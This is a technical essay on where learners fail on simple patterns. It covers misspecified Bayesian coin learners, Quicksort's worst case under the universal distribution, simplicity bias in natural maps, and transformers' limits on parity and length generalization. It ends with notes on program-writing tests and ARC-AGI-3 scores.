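Suppose a learner considers only two coins, one that lands heads 40% of the time and one that does so 60% of the time, while the real coin lands heads 55% of the time. Each head shifts the odds by 0.585 bits towards the 60% coin, and each tail shifts them back by the same amount. The average shift is 0.0585 bits per toss towards the 60% coin. After 1,000 tosses, the odds for that coin are typically around 2⁵⁸ to 1, although it is the wrong coin. The loss is small here, at about 0.007 bits per toss, because the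 60% coin is quite close to the real one.

As with the driving system at the fork, the learner's stated uncertainty doesn't reveal the mistake. Jewson notes that the width of its probability distribution around the nearest hypothesis no longer matches the real sampling error. Training several copies of a model and checking whether they disagree can also miss the mistake. Kato and colleagues point out that the copies usually share a hypothesis class, so they can all leave out the truth.

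The alternating string is much further from both coins. Let the two-coin learner start with equal probabilities on the 40% and 60% coins, and count a 1 as heads. The string 0101... then produces a cycle:

| Point in the string | Probability of the 40% coin | Forecast for the correct next symbol | Bits needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before each 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.000 |
| Before each 1 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 1.059 |

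After a 0, the 40% coin becomes more likely, and the next 1 cancels that evidence exactly. Each pair of symbols has probability 0.24 and takes 2.059 bits, so the learner loses about 1.03 bits per symbol however long the string is. It needs about 1,029 bits for the 1,000-symbol string, slightly more than the fair-coin learner.

Berk's theorem does not single out either coin here, because both are equally far from a sequence with half 1s. *The Uniqueness of Exponential Second-Order Expected Utility* (2026) notes that a learner need not converge when several hypotheses tie. With real fair-coin tosses, the two-coin learner's odds would vary more widely than with perfect alternation. After 10,000 tosses, they typically differ from even by a factor of about 2⁵⁸, so the learner is almost certain of one coin and may later be almost certain of the other. Its average loss would again be about 1.03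 bits per toss, so by this measure it predicts perfect alternation no better than random tosses.

### When the learner does worse than its nearest hypothesis

A Bayesian learner may not concentrate its probability on the nearest hypothesis, even when only one hypothesis is nearest. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen fitted curves to data in which about half the points were scattered around a flat line and the rest sat exactly at a single point on it. Under every hypothesis, the noise was the same everywhere. The flat line was the best hypothesis and had a substantial prior probability. But as the data grew, the learner moved its probability to more and more complicated curves, which predicted badly. When they removed the points that lay exactly on the line, ordinary Bayesian learning worked well.

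The predictions did badly on squared error, the squared distance between the predicted and actual values, but the average over all the curves still did well on surprisal. The failure would therefore not appear as a large number of excess bits over the flat-line hypothesis. Grünwald and van Ommen also caution that it needs further study in real data.

They reduce the problem with a learning rate, an exponent below 1 that weakens the effect of each observation. In one example, their method chose a rate of about 0.4. The same rate would reduce the two-coin learner's loss on the alternating string only from 1.03 to 1.01 bits per symbol, because slower learning does not add the missing hypothesis that the symbols alternate.

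### Inputs that depend on the learner

Berk's theorem assumes that the learner's behaviour does not affect the data. *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (2026) states this condition explicitly. The assumption fails when other agents predict the learner and respond to it, and these are the settings in which something close to a diagonal string can realistically occur.

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One wins if the coins match, and the other wins if they differ. Suppose the player who wins on a match uses a computable predictor and shows the side it rates as more likely for the opponent. An opponent with a copy of the predictor can win every round by showing the less likely side, and those moves are the predictor's diagonal string. The opponent only has to run the predictor and doesn't need a short description of it, so the 1.6-trillion-symbol threshold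 does not prevent this. Even a rough model of the predictor is enough if it identifies the favoured side.

Adding the hypothesis that the opponent is doing this changes the first player's predictor, and an opponent who copies the new version can defeat it in the same way. Game theorists call the general difficulty the grain-of-truth problem. A player's prior has a grain of truth if it gives positive probability to the strategies the other players actually use. The problem is to find a large class of strategies that also contains the best responses of players who are learning about that class.

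*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) addresses this problem with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that can be asked whether a program outputs 1 with probability above a given number p. The program may itself consult the oracle. The oracle must answer correctly if the probability is above or below p, but may answer randomly if the probability equals p.

The oracle's random answers block the diagonal construction. Suppose a program queries the oracle on whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above one half, then does the opposite of the answer. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would always output 0, and if it always answered no, the program would always output 1, so either answer would be wrong. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) notes that every reflective oracle must therefore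 answer yes with probability exactly one half, which makes the program's output a fair coin toss. In matching pennies, this corresponds to both players choosing at random, which is the game's equilibrium. The predictor still needs 1 bit per round, but it no longer misses any pattern, because the opponent's moves are truly random.

Reflective oracles are not computable, but *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* proves that one of them is limit-computable, meaning that a program can make successive guesses that eventually approach the oracle's answers. The 2025 work extends this method from two symbols to larger sets and constructs limit-computable grains of truth for all computable games played in successive moves. As with Solomonoff's predictor, a program that must act at a set time can use only an approximation, and an opponent who can run that approximation before moving can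 still produce its diagonal string.

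## Sorted lists and the weight of simple inputs

Quicksort, a standard way to sort a list, shows how much a single regular input can slow a method that assumes random ones. The simplest version takes the first item as its pivot and compares every other item with it. Smaller items go into one group and larger items into another, and each group keeps its original order. The method then repeats this on each group until no group has more than one item.

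Programmers often judge such a method by its average number of comparisons when every ordering of the list is equally likely. For n items the average is 2(n + 1)Hₙ − 4n, where Hₙ is the sum 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/n. For 1,000 items the average is about 11,000 comparisons. But if the list is already in order, the first item is always the smallest, so the first 999 comparisons set aside only one item, the next 998 set aside one more, and so on. The total is 499,500 comparisons, about 45 times the average.

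Under the random-order model, a sorted list of 1,000 different items has probability 1/1000!, or about 10^−2568. Its surprisal is 8,529 bits, the same as every other ordering. An alternative code that reserves half its probability for sorted order encodes the list in 1 bit, so the list has 8,528 excess bits.

Even a tester who had not thought of sorted order in advance could reject the random-order model. *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?* (2025) compares this to the correction statisticians make when any of many events would have counted as a surprise. Suppose it takes 100 bits to describe the property of being sorted. About 2¹⁰⁰ properties are that simple, so the tester multiplies the list's probability by 2¹⁰⁰, which still gives only about 2⁻⁸⁴²⁹.

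In *Average case complexity under the universal distribution equals worst-case complexity* (1992), Li and Vitányi write that the lists programs have to sort are "very likely to be sorted or almost sorted". They repeat the point in *Average-Case Analysis Using Kolmogorov Complexity* (1997), but give no data in either. Sorted lists don't have to be very common to matter, though. If one list in 44 is already sorted and the rest are in random order, the average number of comparisons doubles.

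Quicksort is also slow on nearly sorted lists. If someone moves one item of a sorted list to a different place, Quicksort still needs at least 250,000 comparisons. There are about a million such lists, and their combined probability under the random-order model is about 10 to the power minus 2,562.

Quicksort can be slow on sorted lists because of how the pivot is chosen, not because the lists are hard to sort. Many programmers choose pivots at random instead, which removes the slowdown. In *On the Adaptiveness of Quicksort*, Brodal (2004) even found that Quicksort's running time falls as lists become more nearly sorted, by a factor of nearly two.

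### Average cost under the universal distribution

Every list that requires the maximum of 499,500 comparisons is highly regular. Each pivot must be the smallest or largest item left, so 999 bits, one per pivot, are enough to describe the ordering, compared with 8,529 bits for an arbitrary ordering.

Li and Vitányi show that the slowest inputs also have shorter descriptions than typical inputs for any algorithm whose average running time, over equally likely inputs, is far below its worst. These slow inputs must be few, or they would raise the average. A program can therefore list them, and an input's position in the list is enough to describe it. In their example, this description is only about log n bits shorter than a typical one for inputs of n bits, a much smaller saving than for the worst Quicksort lists.

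The universal distribution gives extra weight to inputs with short descriptions, including those that make an algorithm slow. Write m(x) for the weight of an input x, which is about 2 to the power minus K(x), and T(n) for the longest running time on any input of length n. Li and Vitányi prove that, for any algorithm that always finishes, the average running time under m on inputs of length n is at least T(n)/c, where c does not depend on n. An average can't exceed the worst case, so the two are of the same order. Quicksort's average running time therefore grows like n² under the universal distribution, compared with n log n under random order.

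The proof has four steps:

1. Write a program that runs the algorithm on every input of length n and picks the first one, in alphabetical order, with the maximum cost T(n). Call this input w.
2. Define a distribution P that takes all the weight m gives to inputs of length n and puts it on w. A program can approximate P from below, because a program can approximate m from below.
3. The universal distribution gives every input at least 1/c of its probability under any distribution of this kind. Therefore w has at least 1/c of m's total weight for length n.
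4. Even if every other input cost nothing, w alone would bring the average to T(n)/c.

The constant c is roughly 2^L, where L is the length in bits of the shortest program for P. Most of that program picks out the worst inputs, and each bit added to it halves the guaranteed average.

This makes the theorem weak at practical sizes. With 1,000 items, Quicksort's worst case is only 45 times its random-order average, so the theorem's lower bound on the average exceeds the random-order average only if L is at most 5. If L is 30, c is about a billion, and the bound exceeds the random-order average only once lists reach around 100 billion items. L also depends on the programming language, and would be small in a language with a one-symbol command for "sorted list". As Sterkenburg notes, two universal distributions can differ by any ratio in the probability they give to a particular sequence.

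The proof uses no special property of running time, so a learner's total prediction loss could take its place. For a large network, though, c could be enormous, because the program that picks out the worst inputs would have to contain the network or some shortcut for it, as would the program for a diagonal string.

Li and Vitányi also argue that real inputs are often distributed close to m, because a typical input from a computable process with distribution P has a similar probability under P and under m, up to a constant that depends on P. But random order is also a computable distribution with a very short program. Typical lists from it have no short description, and their probabilities under P and m roughly agree. The sorted list is an exception, because its probability is far higher under m than under P. Computability alone therefore does not make sorted lists common. Whether they are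 common depends on the processes that produce the lists.

### Evidence from natural processes

The universal distribution describes a universal computer that runs random programs, and *Time Series Correlations and Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) observes that natural settings have neither. Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, looked for a weaker version of the same pattern in more ordinary systems. They studied maps, which are rules that turn each of many inputs into one output, and asked how often a random input leads to each output.

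Their argument begins with a person who has the map. This person can run it on every input, work out the probability P(x) of each output x, and give likely outputs short codewords. A likely output therefore has a short description, provided that the map is also short to describe. This gives an upper limit on the probability of an output:

P(x) ≲ 2^(−aK̃(x) − b),

where K̃(x) is an estimate of the output's complexity and a and b are constants for the map. The estimate comes from a compression method that counts the distinct patterns in a string. The map should also be nonlinear, have many possible outputs and far more inputs than outputs, and not produce mostly pseudorandom strings, which a compressor would wrongly rate as complex.

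Dingle and colleagues tested the limit on four systems and added a random matrix as a contrast:

| Map | Input | Output | Share of outputs that accounts for half the inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNA folding | Sequence of 55 bases | Pattern of bonds | Under 0.1% |
| Biological clock | 15 parameters of nine equations | Rises and falls of a chemical over 50 steps | 2% |
| Financial trading model | Random market movements | Price above or below its usual level over 40 steps | 0.6% |
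| Plant-growth rules | Rules of up to nine symbols | Branching shape | 3% |
| Random 32 × 32 matrix | 32 bits | 32 bits | Under 0.1% |

In the first four systems, the probability of an output fell roughly exponentially as its complexity rose, and the predicted limit fitted well. With the random matrix, some outputs were also much more common than others, but the common ones were no simpler than the rest. The matrix's 1,024 random entries make the map complex, and they largely determine which outputs are common. When Dingle and colleagues instead built each row of a matrix by shifting a single simple row, simple outputs became more likely again.

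Researchers have since found the same bias in other systems, and *Bounding phenotype transition probabilities via conditional complexity* lists protein structures, simple computing machines and deep neural networks among them. There is still no general account of which systems have the bias, according to *Exploring Simplicity Bias in 1D Dynamical Systems*. Most of these results come from models run on random inputs, and inputs in nature may not be random.

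A more serious limitation is that the formula sets only an upper limit on how common an output of a given complexity can be, so a simple output may still be rare. Alaskandarani and Dingle (2022), in *Low complexity, low probability patterns and consequences for algorithmic probability applications*, found many simple but rare outputs in all four of the systems they studied. One system used World Bank economic series that earlier researchers had turned into 16-bit strings, with a 1 for each value above the series' average and a 0 for each value below it. A string that changed once, from 0s to 1s, was about 1,000 times as common as a string of 1s with a single 0 in the middle, although the two had the same estimated complexity. Steady growth produces the first string, while the second needs one very low value among high ones.

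Alaskandarani and Dingle suspect that alternation is another simple pattern that nature seldom produces, because frequent change tends to use energy, though pendulums are an exception. In the World Bank data, strings with more changes between 0 and 1 were less common than other strings of the same complexity, with correlations between −0.42 and −0.80. The RNA structures and a simple computing machine showed a similar trend, but a set of random polynomial curves did not. The string 0101... may therefore be a poor guide to how often natural data contain simple patterns in general.

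Complexity still helps predict which outputs are common. Alaskandarani and Dingle guessed which of two outputs was more common by choosing the simpler one, and were right 78% to 82% of the time when they drew the pairs in proportion to frequency. When they drew every distinct output with equal probability, accuracy for the simple computing machine, their most thoroughly sampled system, fell from 79% to 63%. Accuracy fell because outputs far below the limit are individually rare and make up little of what a system produces. *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* explains that such outputs come from unusually simple inputs, of which there are few.

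### Strings from images, genes and files

In *On the Algorithmic Nature of the World* (2009), Zenil and Delahaye compared real data more directly with the output of simple computers. The real data came from random images on Wikimedia Commons, 100 human genes and 100 files from a hard drive, all converted to 0s and 1s. They also ran a sample of 2,000 machines from each of three kinds: Turing machines, cellular automata (rows of cells that update by a fixed rule) and tag systems, which repeatedly delete symbols from the front of a string and add others at the end. They cut the data and the machines' output into strings of four to seven bits and ranked the strings by frequency.

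For four-bit strings, rank correlations between real data and machine output ranged from 0.04 (images and cellular automata) to 0.52 (genes and tag systems). For seven-bit strings, none was above 0.15. Zenil and Delahaye concluded that the physical world is statistically similar to the simulated one, but these correlations seem too weak to support that.

The machines also produced different rankings. At four bits, the correlation between tag systems and cellular automata was only 0.02, so there was no single ranking for the real data to match. *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* shows that the probabilities of short strings can depend drastically on the choice of universal computer.

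The strings 0000 and 1111 were the most common in both the hard-drive files and the cellular automata. Each made up 9.3% of the hard-drive strings and about 35% of the cellular automata's, compared with 6.25% if all sixteen strings were equally common. The alternating strings 0101 and 1010 ranked third and fourth for the cellular automata but last for the hard drive. This agrees with Alaskandarani and Dingle's suspicion about alternation, although the lowest hard-drive frequencies are almost equal.

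### Whether networks favour the same simple patterns

If simple patterns are common in the world and a network also gives them high probability, regular inputs that the network's model rules out should be rarer than the theory of computable learners might suggest. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue for both premises in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*. Under the no free lunch theorem, every learner does equally well on average over all possible problems. They argue that this average has little bearing on practice because almost all of those problems have random, incompressible answers, whereas real datasets compress well.

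They tested GPT-3, a language model from 2020, on number sequences made by short formulas. The formulas combined only the number 2 and the position i in the sequence, using addition, multiplication and whole-number division. For example, (2 + i) × i produces 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. They measured a sequence's complexity by the length of its shortest formula. On average, the probability GPT-3 gave a sequence fell exponentially as its complexity rose, and larger versions of the model gave simple sequences more probability than smaller ones did.

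Training on human text might account for that result, so Goldblum and colleagues also tested untrained GPT-2 models with random parameters. These models generated strings of ten symbols, and the researchers measured each string's complexity by the length of its repeating block. Strings with shorter blocks were again exponentially more likely, and training strengthened this preference. In another experiment, the researchers arranged tables of data, such as records of airline delays, as if they were images. Convolutional networks, which are designed for images, still learned to predict well from them.

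These experiments are evidence against the idea that networks miss the most common simple patterns, such as plain repetition, but they are weaker evidence about simple patterns in general. The GPT-3 result is an average over sequences of the same complexity, so individual simple sequences could still have very low probability, like the rare simple strings in the World Bank data. The complexity measures also cover only arithmetic formulas and repeated blocks.

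The diagonal argument shows that no network can favour every simple pattern. Goldblum and colleagues add a more practical limit, which is that a transformer does a bounded amount of computation for each input, so it cannot carry out many simple algorithms. They cite work in which transformers fail on simple recursive problems. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018), an earlier argument for the same bias in networks, also says networks should fail to predict the output of a good pseudorandom generator, although the generator's program is short.

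Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, question whether the kind of simplicity a network favours is the kind found in the world. The simplicity of an individual hypothesis depends on the language that describes it, and they know of no theorem that links it to success on new data. Existing theorems concern the simplicity of whole classes of hypotheses, or assume that the right hypothesis is one the learner favours. A network could therefore have a strong bias towards patterns that are simple in its own terms and still do badly on patterns that are simple in a programmer's terms. They cite an argument by Teney and co-authors that the usual bias suits image classification but not some other tasks, including learning from tables. This limits how far Goldblum and colleagues' success with tables supports the general argument.

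Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss two defences of the assumption that simple hypotheses will do well. One is that the world is simple, which they find hard to believe as a general claim. The other is that datasets contain simple patterns partly because of how people collect, classify and organise them. The second defence fits sorted lists better, since a person or another program has usually put them in order. However, people arrange data for their own purposes, and a learner's bias may not favour the resulting order. Alphabetical order, for example, makes it easy to look up a name, but it is the worst case for Quicksort with a first-element pivot.

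## Rule-governed sequences that networks fail to continue

Training determines what a network does on inputs like those in its training data. Many rules can agree on those inputs, and the one the network follows elsewhere depends on its architecture and how it was trained. *Hierarchical Domain Generalization* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that fits five-digit addition perfectly but fails on six-digit numbers. The model has matched a pattern in the data without learning the rule for adding numbers of any length.

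### A sine wave extended as a straight line

Many networks are built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which output zero if their input is negative and otherwise pass it on unchanged. The graph of a network with one input variable and one layer of ReLUs is a chain of straight pieces, and each unit adds at most one bend. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, fitted the curve x² with twelve such units. As they increased the number of data points from 5 to 150, the error fell from 0.399 to 0.052. The extra data mostly moved the bends to better places, and the number of bends in use rose only from 10 to 12.

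A finite network whose output is made of straight pieces can follow a sine wave closely over a limited range, but it can't represent the whole wave. A piece of width h that joins two points on the wave misses it by at most h²/8, so pieces half a unit wide keep the error to about 0.03. Each period needs about 13 such pieces, so the network must grow with the number of periods it covers, although the rule "sin x" stays the same length.

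Beyond the last bend, the output is a single straight line. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) finds that ReLU networks become linear almost immediately outside the training range. Suppose the training data stop where the wave crosses zero on its way up, with a slope of 1. If the network continues at that slope, half a period later it predicts about 3.14, while the wave is back at 0. If its forecast is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the alternative code uses the same bell curve centred on the sine wave, that one point has

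3.14² / (2 × 0.1²) × log₂ e ≈ 712 excess bits.

If the data stop at a crest instead, the line is flat, the error half a period later is 2, and the point has about 289 excess bits. These are confident errors, like those of the Transformer that expanded photographs.

*Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It* (2020) proves that networks of ReLU or tanh units cannot extrapolate a periodic function. At very large inputs, ReLU networks follow a straight line and tanh networks level off at a constant. The proof uses only how a unit behaves at very large positive and negative inputs, so it extends to variants such as Swish and Leaky ReLU.

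Large networks with many inputs may also level off. In experiments on eight datasets by Kang and co-authors, cited by Rocha and colleagues, networks' outputs drifted towards a constant as inputs became less familiar. This constant was close to the one that gives the lowest average training loss. For a sine wave it would be about 0, and a guess of 0 is never wrong by more than 1, so the network would lose far fewer bits than one that extends a straight line.

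Rocha and colleagues separate two conditions for correct extrapolation. The network must be able to represent the rule, and the training data must distinguish that rule from the others the network can represent. A ReLU network trained on both sides of the corner in |x| extrapolates with almost no error because it can represent a V shape. A large enough network can also represent a sawtooth with fifty teeth, but training on three teeth does not determine the other 47. Retraining on all fifty could correct the error. With an endless wave, retraining on more periods only moves the point where the network's output becomes a straight line.

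The choice of inputs matters too. If h is the spacing between samples, a sine wave obeys the rule

next value = 2 cos(h) × current value − previous value.

This rule is linear, so a ReLU network can represent it exactly if its inputs are the last two values instead of the time. The network can continue the wave by taking its own predictions as inputs, although small errors in the two coefficients gradually change the wave's period or height. *Periodic Extrapolative Generalisation in Neural Networks* (2022) reports that recurrent networks, which process a signal step by step, continued signals reasonably well past the training range, except where the most recent values were a poor guide to the next one.

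### Parity

A string of 0s and 1s has even parity if it contains an even number of 1s. A program can compute parity with one bit of memory by starting at "even" and switching between "even" and "odd" at every 1. Yet transformers that learn parity on short strings fail on longer ones. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites four separate sets of experiments that found this.

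If a network's answers on long strings are no better than chance, it loses 1 bit per answer compared with a code that computes parity, or 20 excess bits over twenty answers. The loss is small and steady because the network gives both possible answers about equal probability, whereas on the extended sine wave it can lose hundreds of bits on a single point.

Researchers first tried to explain such failures with the Chomsky hierarchy, which ranks sets of strings by the kind of memory a machine needs to recognise them. The largest study, in 2022, trained 20,910 models. According to Rocha and colleagues, the type of architecture predicted which tasks a model would extend to new inputs, and more data and longer training did not help when the architecture was unsuitable for the task.

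For transformers, however, the Chomsky hierarchy is a poor guide to which tasks are difficult. Parity, which is whether a string has an even or odd number of 1s, is on the lowest level, the regular languages, which a machine with a fixed number of memory states can recognize. Transformers do better on majority, which is whether a string has more 1s than 0s, although no such machine can decide it for strings of every length.

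### Rules that a counting program can express

C-RASP, or Counting RASP, is a small programming language that describes what transformers can compute. At each position in a string, a C-RASP program can check the current symbol and count how many positions so far meet a condition. It can compare sums of these counts with a fixed number and combine the results with "and" and "not". Conditions can themselves contain counts.

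A C-RASP program can decide majority with a single comparison. A short program can also recognise the alternating string 0101... by checking that, at every position, the number of 0s so far is equal to the number of 1s or one greater. C-RASP therefore covers the simplest rule that the coin learner misses. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, use the same method to recognise balanced brackets nested up to four deep.

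C-RASP cannot express parity. As a count grows, the result of comparing it with a fixed number changes once, whereas parity changes with every additional 1. Nesting counts does not solve this. Yang, Veseli and colleagues (2026) note in *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* that C-RASP contains no non-trivial finite group, and parity's two states, which swap at every 1, form the smallest such group.

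The language C-RASP predicts length generalization. Huang and co-authors proved in 2025 that, under an idealised form of training, transformers extend a rule to longer strings if C-RASP can express it. Experimental results have largely matched this, and transformers usually fail on longer strings when C-RASP cannot express the rule.

*Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* gives the first procedure for deciding which regular languages C-RASP covers. Its opening example compares two very similar rules. One builds strings from the blocks ab and bbaa in any order, and the other from ab and aabb. Transformers trained on strings of up to 50 symbols and tested on strings of up to 150 performed very differently on the two rules.

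A program for the first rule can treat each a as a step up and each b as a step down. The block bbaa passes through height −1 twice, and the next symbol must be b on the way down and a on the way up. To tell the two visits apart, the program subtracts twice the number of visits to −2 from the number of visits to −1, which gives 1 on the way down and 0 on the way up. The second rule has no C-RASP program, although a person would find it just as simple.

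### How long the training strings must be

Even if C-RASP can express a rule, a network may need very long training strings to learn it. In *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization*, Chen, Ma and Li (2025) study an ideal learner that receives the right answer for every string up to some length and picks the simplest rule that fits those answers. They ask what length guarantees that this rule is correct for longer strings.

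Strings of up to 2n − 2 symbols are enough to tell apart any two rules that machines with n states can follow. Parity needs two states, so strings of up to two symbols are enough. The strings 0, 1, 10 and 11 show what each symbol does in each state. A learner that searches among these machines could therefore learn parity from a handful of examples, whereas transformers fail to learn it even from far longer strings. Those strings contain enough information to identify parity, but transformers tend to learn other rules that fit them.

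| Rules the ideal learner searches | Training length that suffices | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Machines with n states | 2n − 2 | Chen and colleagues |
| One-layer C-RASP with constants up to about T | Proportional to T² | Chen and colleagues |
| C-RASP without negative coefficients | Exponential in the program's size | Yang and colleagues |
| C-RASP with two or more layers | No computable bound | Yang and colleagues |
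| Context-free grammars | No computable bound | Chen and colleagues |

The third row matters most in practice, because this version of C-RASP is equivalent to transformers that store numbers with a fixed precision. The length can be exponential because numbers take few bits to write in a program. For example, a learner needs a string with exactly 1,001 ones to tell "more than 1,000 ones" from "more than 1,001 ones", but a program can store either number in ten bits.

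The proof that general C-RASP has no computable bound works by contradiction:

1. Suppose a procedure could take the size of a program and calculate a sufficient training length.
2. Any two different programs of that size would then give different answers on some string within that length.
3. By comparing a program with one that rejects everything, the procedure could decide whether the program accepts any string at all.
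4. But a C-RASP program can encode an equation such as x × y = z, by accepting only strings in which the numbers of three symbols satisfy it. More complicated programs can encode any polynomial equation in whole numbers.
5. No procedure can decide which of these equations have solutions, so the supposed procedure cannot exist.

This is a worst case. Transformers often extend simple rules after modest training. The length of the training examples can matter more than the size of the model. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues describe experiments in which models with 50 million to 3 billion parameters all failed to add 20-digit numbers after training on 15-digit ones. After training on 30-digit numbers, models could add 60-digit ones.

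Zetzsche and colleagues use a variant of parity to show that transformers can fail to extend a rule that C-RASP can express. If a string may contain at most 2k ones, C-RASP can express even parity by listing the allowed counts (0, 2, 4, and so on up to 2k). Yet transformers fail to extend this rule even with a limit of around 50 ones.

This is probably because the list grows with k. Zetzsche and colleagues prove that the number of training examples that guarantees success is at most exponential in the size of the program, which gives capped parity a bound exponential in k. The rule "more than k ones", which transformers extended almost perfectly, needs only enough symbols to write k, so its bound is polynomial in k. These upper bounds fit the results but do not prove that capped parity needs exponentially many examples. Parity is simple in a programmer's terms but takes a long description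 in the terms that suit a transformer, a mismatch that Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn warned about.

All these guarantees assume that training covers every short string and that the test uses longer ones. *Hierarchical Domain Generalization* proves that no similar guarantee can hold for every way of dividing inputs between training and use. Among any three yes-or-no rules, at least two agree on each input, so with infinitely many inputs, some pair must agree on infinitely many. A learner trained only on those inputs cannot tell the two rules apart, however many it sees.

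Other architectures can learn parity. In *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks*, Wei (2026) trained a network that works like a cellular automaton, applying one local rule at every position until nothing changes. It computed parity perfectly on strings longer than those in training, and after training on 16-digit addition it added million-digit numbers without error. Its number of steps can grow with the input, whereas a transformer has a fixed number of layers. The design also suits these tasks unusually well, because a carry in addition passes from one digit to the next.

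### What written reasoning adds

A transformer can also take more steps by writing out intermediate results and reading them back, which researchers call chain of thought. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for parity. For the string 1101, the model writes E, O, E, O, for even and odd, and stops when it has written one more letter than there are 1s. The last letter is the answer, here odd. The method needs only alternation and a comparison of two counts. C-RASP can express both, so parity becomes solvable with chain of thought even though C-RASP cannot decide it directly.

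Kraus and colleagues also prove that, with a fixed vocabulary and the usual ways of encoding position, a chain of thought that C-RASP can express solves only problems in the class TC⁰, which circuits of a fixed depth can solve for inputs of any length. Parity is in this class, but evaluating a nested logical formula probably is not. Earlier work had shown that a transformer with chain of thought and suitable parameters can in principle carry out any computation, but training on short examples may not find those parameters.

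The limit disappears if the vocabulary can grow with the problem. Kraus and colleagues give each memory location its own "signpost" token and have the model record each change to a stored value. They prove that, under idealised training, a transformer can then learn to simulate any Turing machine on inputs longer than those in training.

In one set of experiments, transformers trained from scratch did not extend chains of thought to longer problems in parity, logical formulas or permutations. Adding signposts and records of changes to the chains of thought improved the results, and similar formatting helped pretrained language models with up to 70 billion parameters. Whether a model can continue a rule may therefore depend on how it writes down its working.

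### Short programs for given sequences

A model can also write a program that produces the sequence. In *The Kolmogorov Test*, Yoran, Zheng and colleagues (2025) gave models a sequence of numbers and asked for the shortest program that prints it.

One example has 74 numbers, including three runs that rise in steps of 3, 1 and 5. The sequence takes 592 bits to store directly, 416 bits with a language model's predictions, and 320 bits as a program in a small language designed for the test. It therefore has 96 excess bits when that language is the alternative code. The model only partly predicted the runs. It gave a probability of 0.25 to the last number in a run of 22, and it lost 11 bits when the next run began.

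The main test used 128-byte sequences of real data, drawn from Wikipedia text, human DNA and recorded speech in three formats. It also used synthetic sequences from random programs that created short lists and then repeated, reversed, interleaved or otherwise changed them. Yoran and colleagues prompted general models to write Python, and trained their own models, called SeqCoder, on a million pairs of synthetic sequences and programs. The table shows how often a model's program printed exactly the right sequence.

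| Data | Llama-3.1-405B | GPT-4o | SeqCoder-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech, 16-bit | 35.6% | 69.5% | 0.0% |
| Speech, 8-bit | 15.0% | 36.4% | 0.1% |
| Speech, main features only | 29.6% | 83.8% | 0.1% |
| DNA | 24.8% | 50.3% | 0.0% |
| Wikipedia text | 6.5% | 54.2% | 0.0% |
| Synthetic | 33.3% | 44.7% | 92.5% |

The general models' results on real data look better than they are. Yoran and colleagues inspected a sample of the correct programs for real sequences and found that over 95% simply contained the sequence itself, sometimes split into parts. On synthetic data, only about 20% did. The general models' correct programs were, on average, longer than the gzip-compressed sequences for every type of data. Many errors were slips such as repeating a character the wrong number of times.

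When SeqCoder's programs for synthetic sequences were correct, they took only 56% as many bits as gzip needed, but SeqCoder almost never reproduced a real sequence. One possible reason is that its training programs could list at most 125 arbitrary values, while the real sequences had 128. Length cannot be the whole explanation, though, because a smaller SeqCoder scored only 6.5% on speech sequences of 64 bytes. Showing the model the result of each line of code as it wrote raised this only to 8.7%.

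The failures on real data do not show how much structure the models missed, because nobody knows the shortest programs for speech or DNA. Also, the general models in the table date from 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

A program doesn't have to be the shortest one to be useful. Silva (2026), in *The program is still there*, points out that a short program has captured some of the structure behind a sequence if it keeps producing the right symbols beyond the part used to find it. A tester could therefore show a model half a sequence, ask for a program, and check the program's output against the other half.

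### Prediction in a single pass

Writing a program is a different task from predicting the next symbol. To predict, the network reads the sequence so far and gives a probability for each possible next token in a single pass. The surprisal of an input is normally calculated from these probabilities. A model may give the right continuation a high probability but be unable to write the program, or it may write the program even though its single-pass probabilities are poor.

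Measuring single-pass failures requires an alternative code that covers many simple rules. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) builds one from 177,591 small programs that print sequences of three symbols. The program that repeats 01 has a weight of 0.0169, so encoding its output takes about 6 bits at any length. A model that assigns equal probability to all three symbols needs 22 bits for the first fourteen symbols, or about 16 excess bits.

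Goldblum and colleagues measured probabilities of this kind in GPT-3 and found that it gave simple number sequences higher probability on average. Most newer tests of rule-finding let the model reason, take notes or run code, so they measure a larger system than the network alone.

### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple computer games without instructions, all of which people can solve. A model has to explore each game, work out its rules and goal, and plan its moves. The score compares the number of actions a model takes with the number people need. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, the best of the leading models it tried, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50% (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*).

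Scores rose quickly, partly because of changes in how the test was run. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official setup. When OpenAI let the model keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories, it scored 38.3%.

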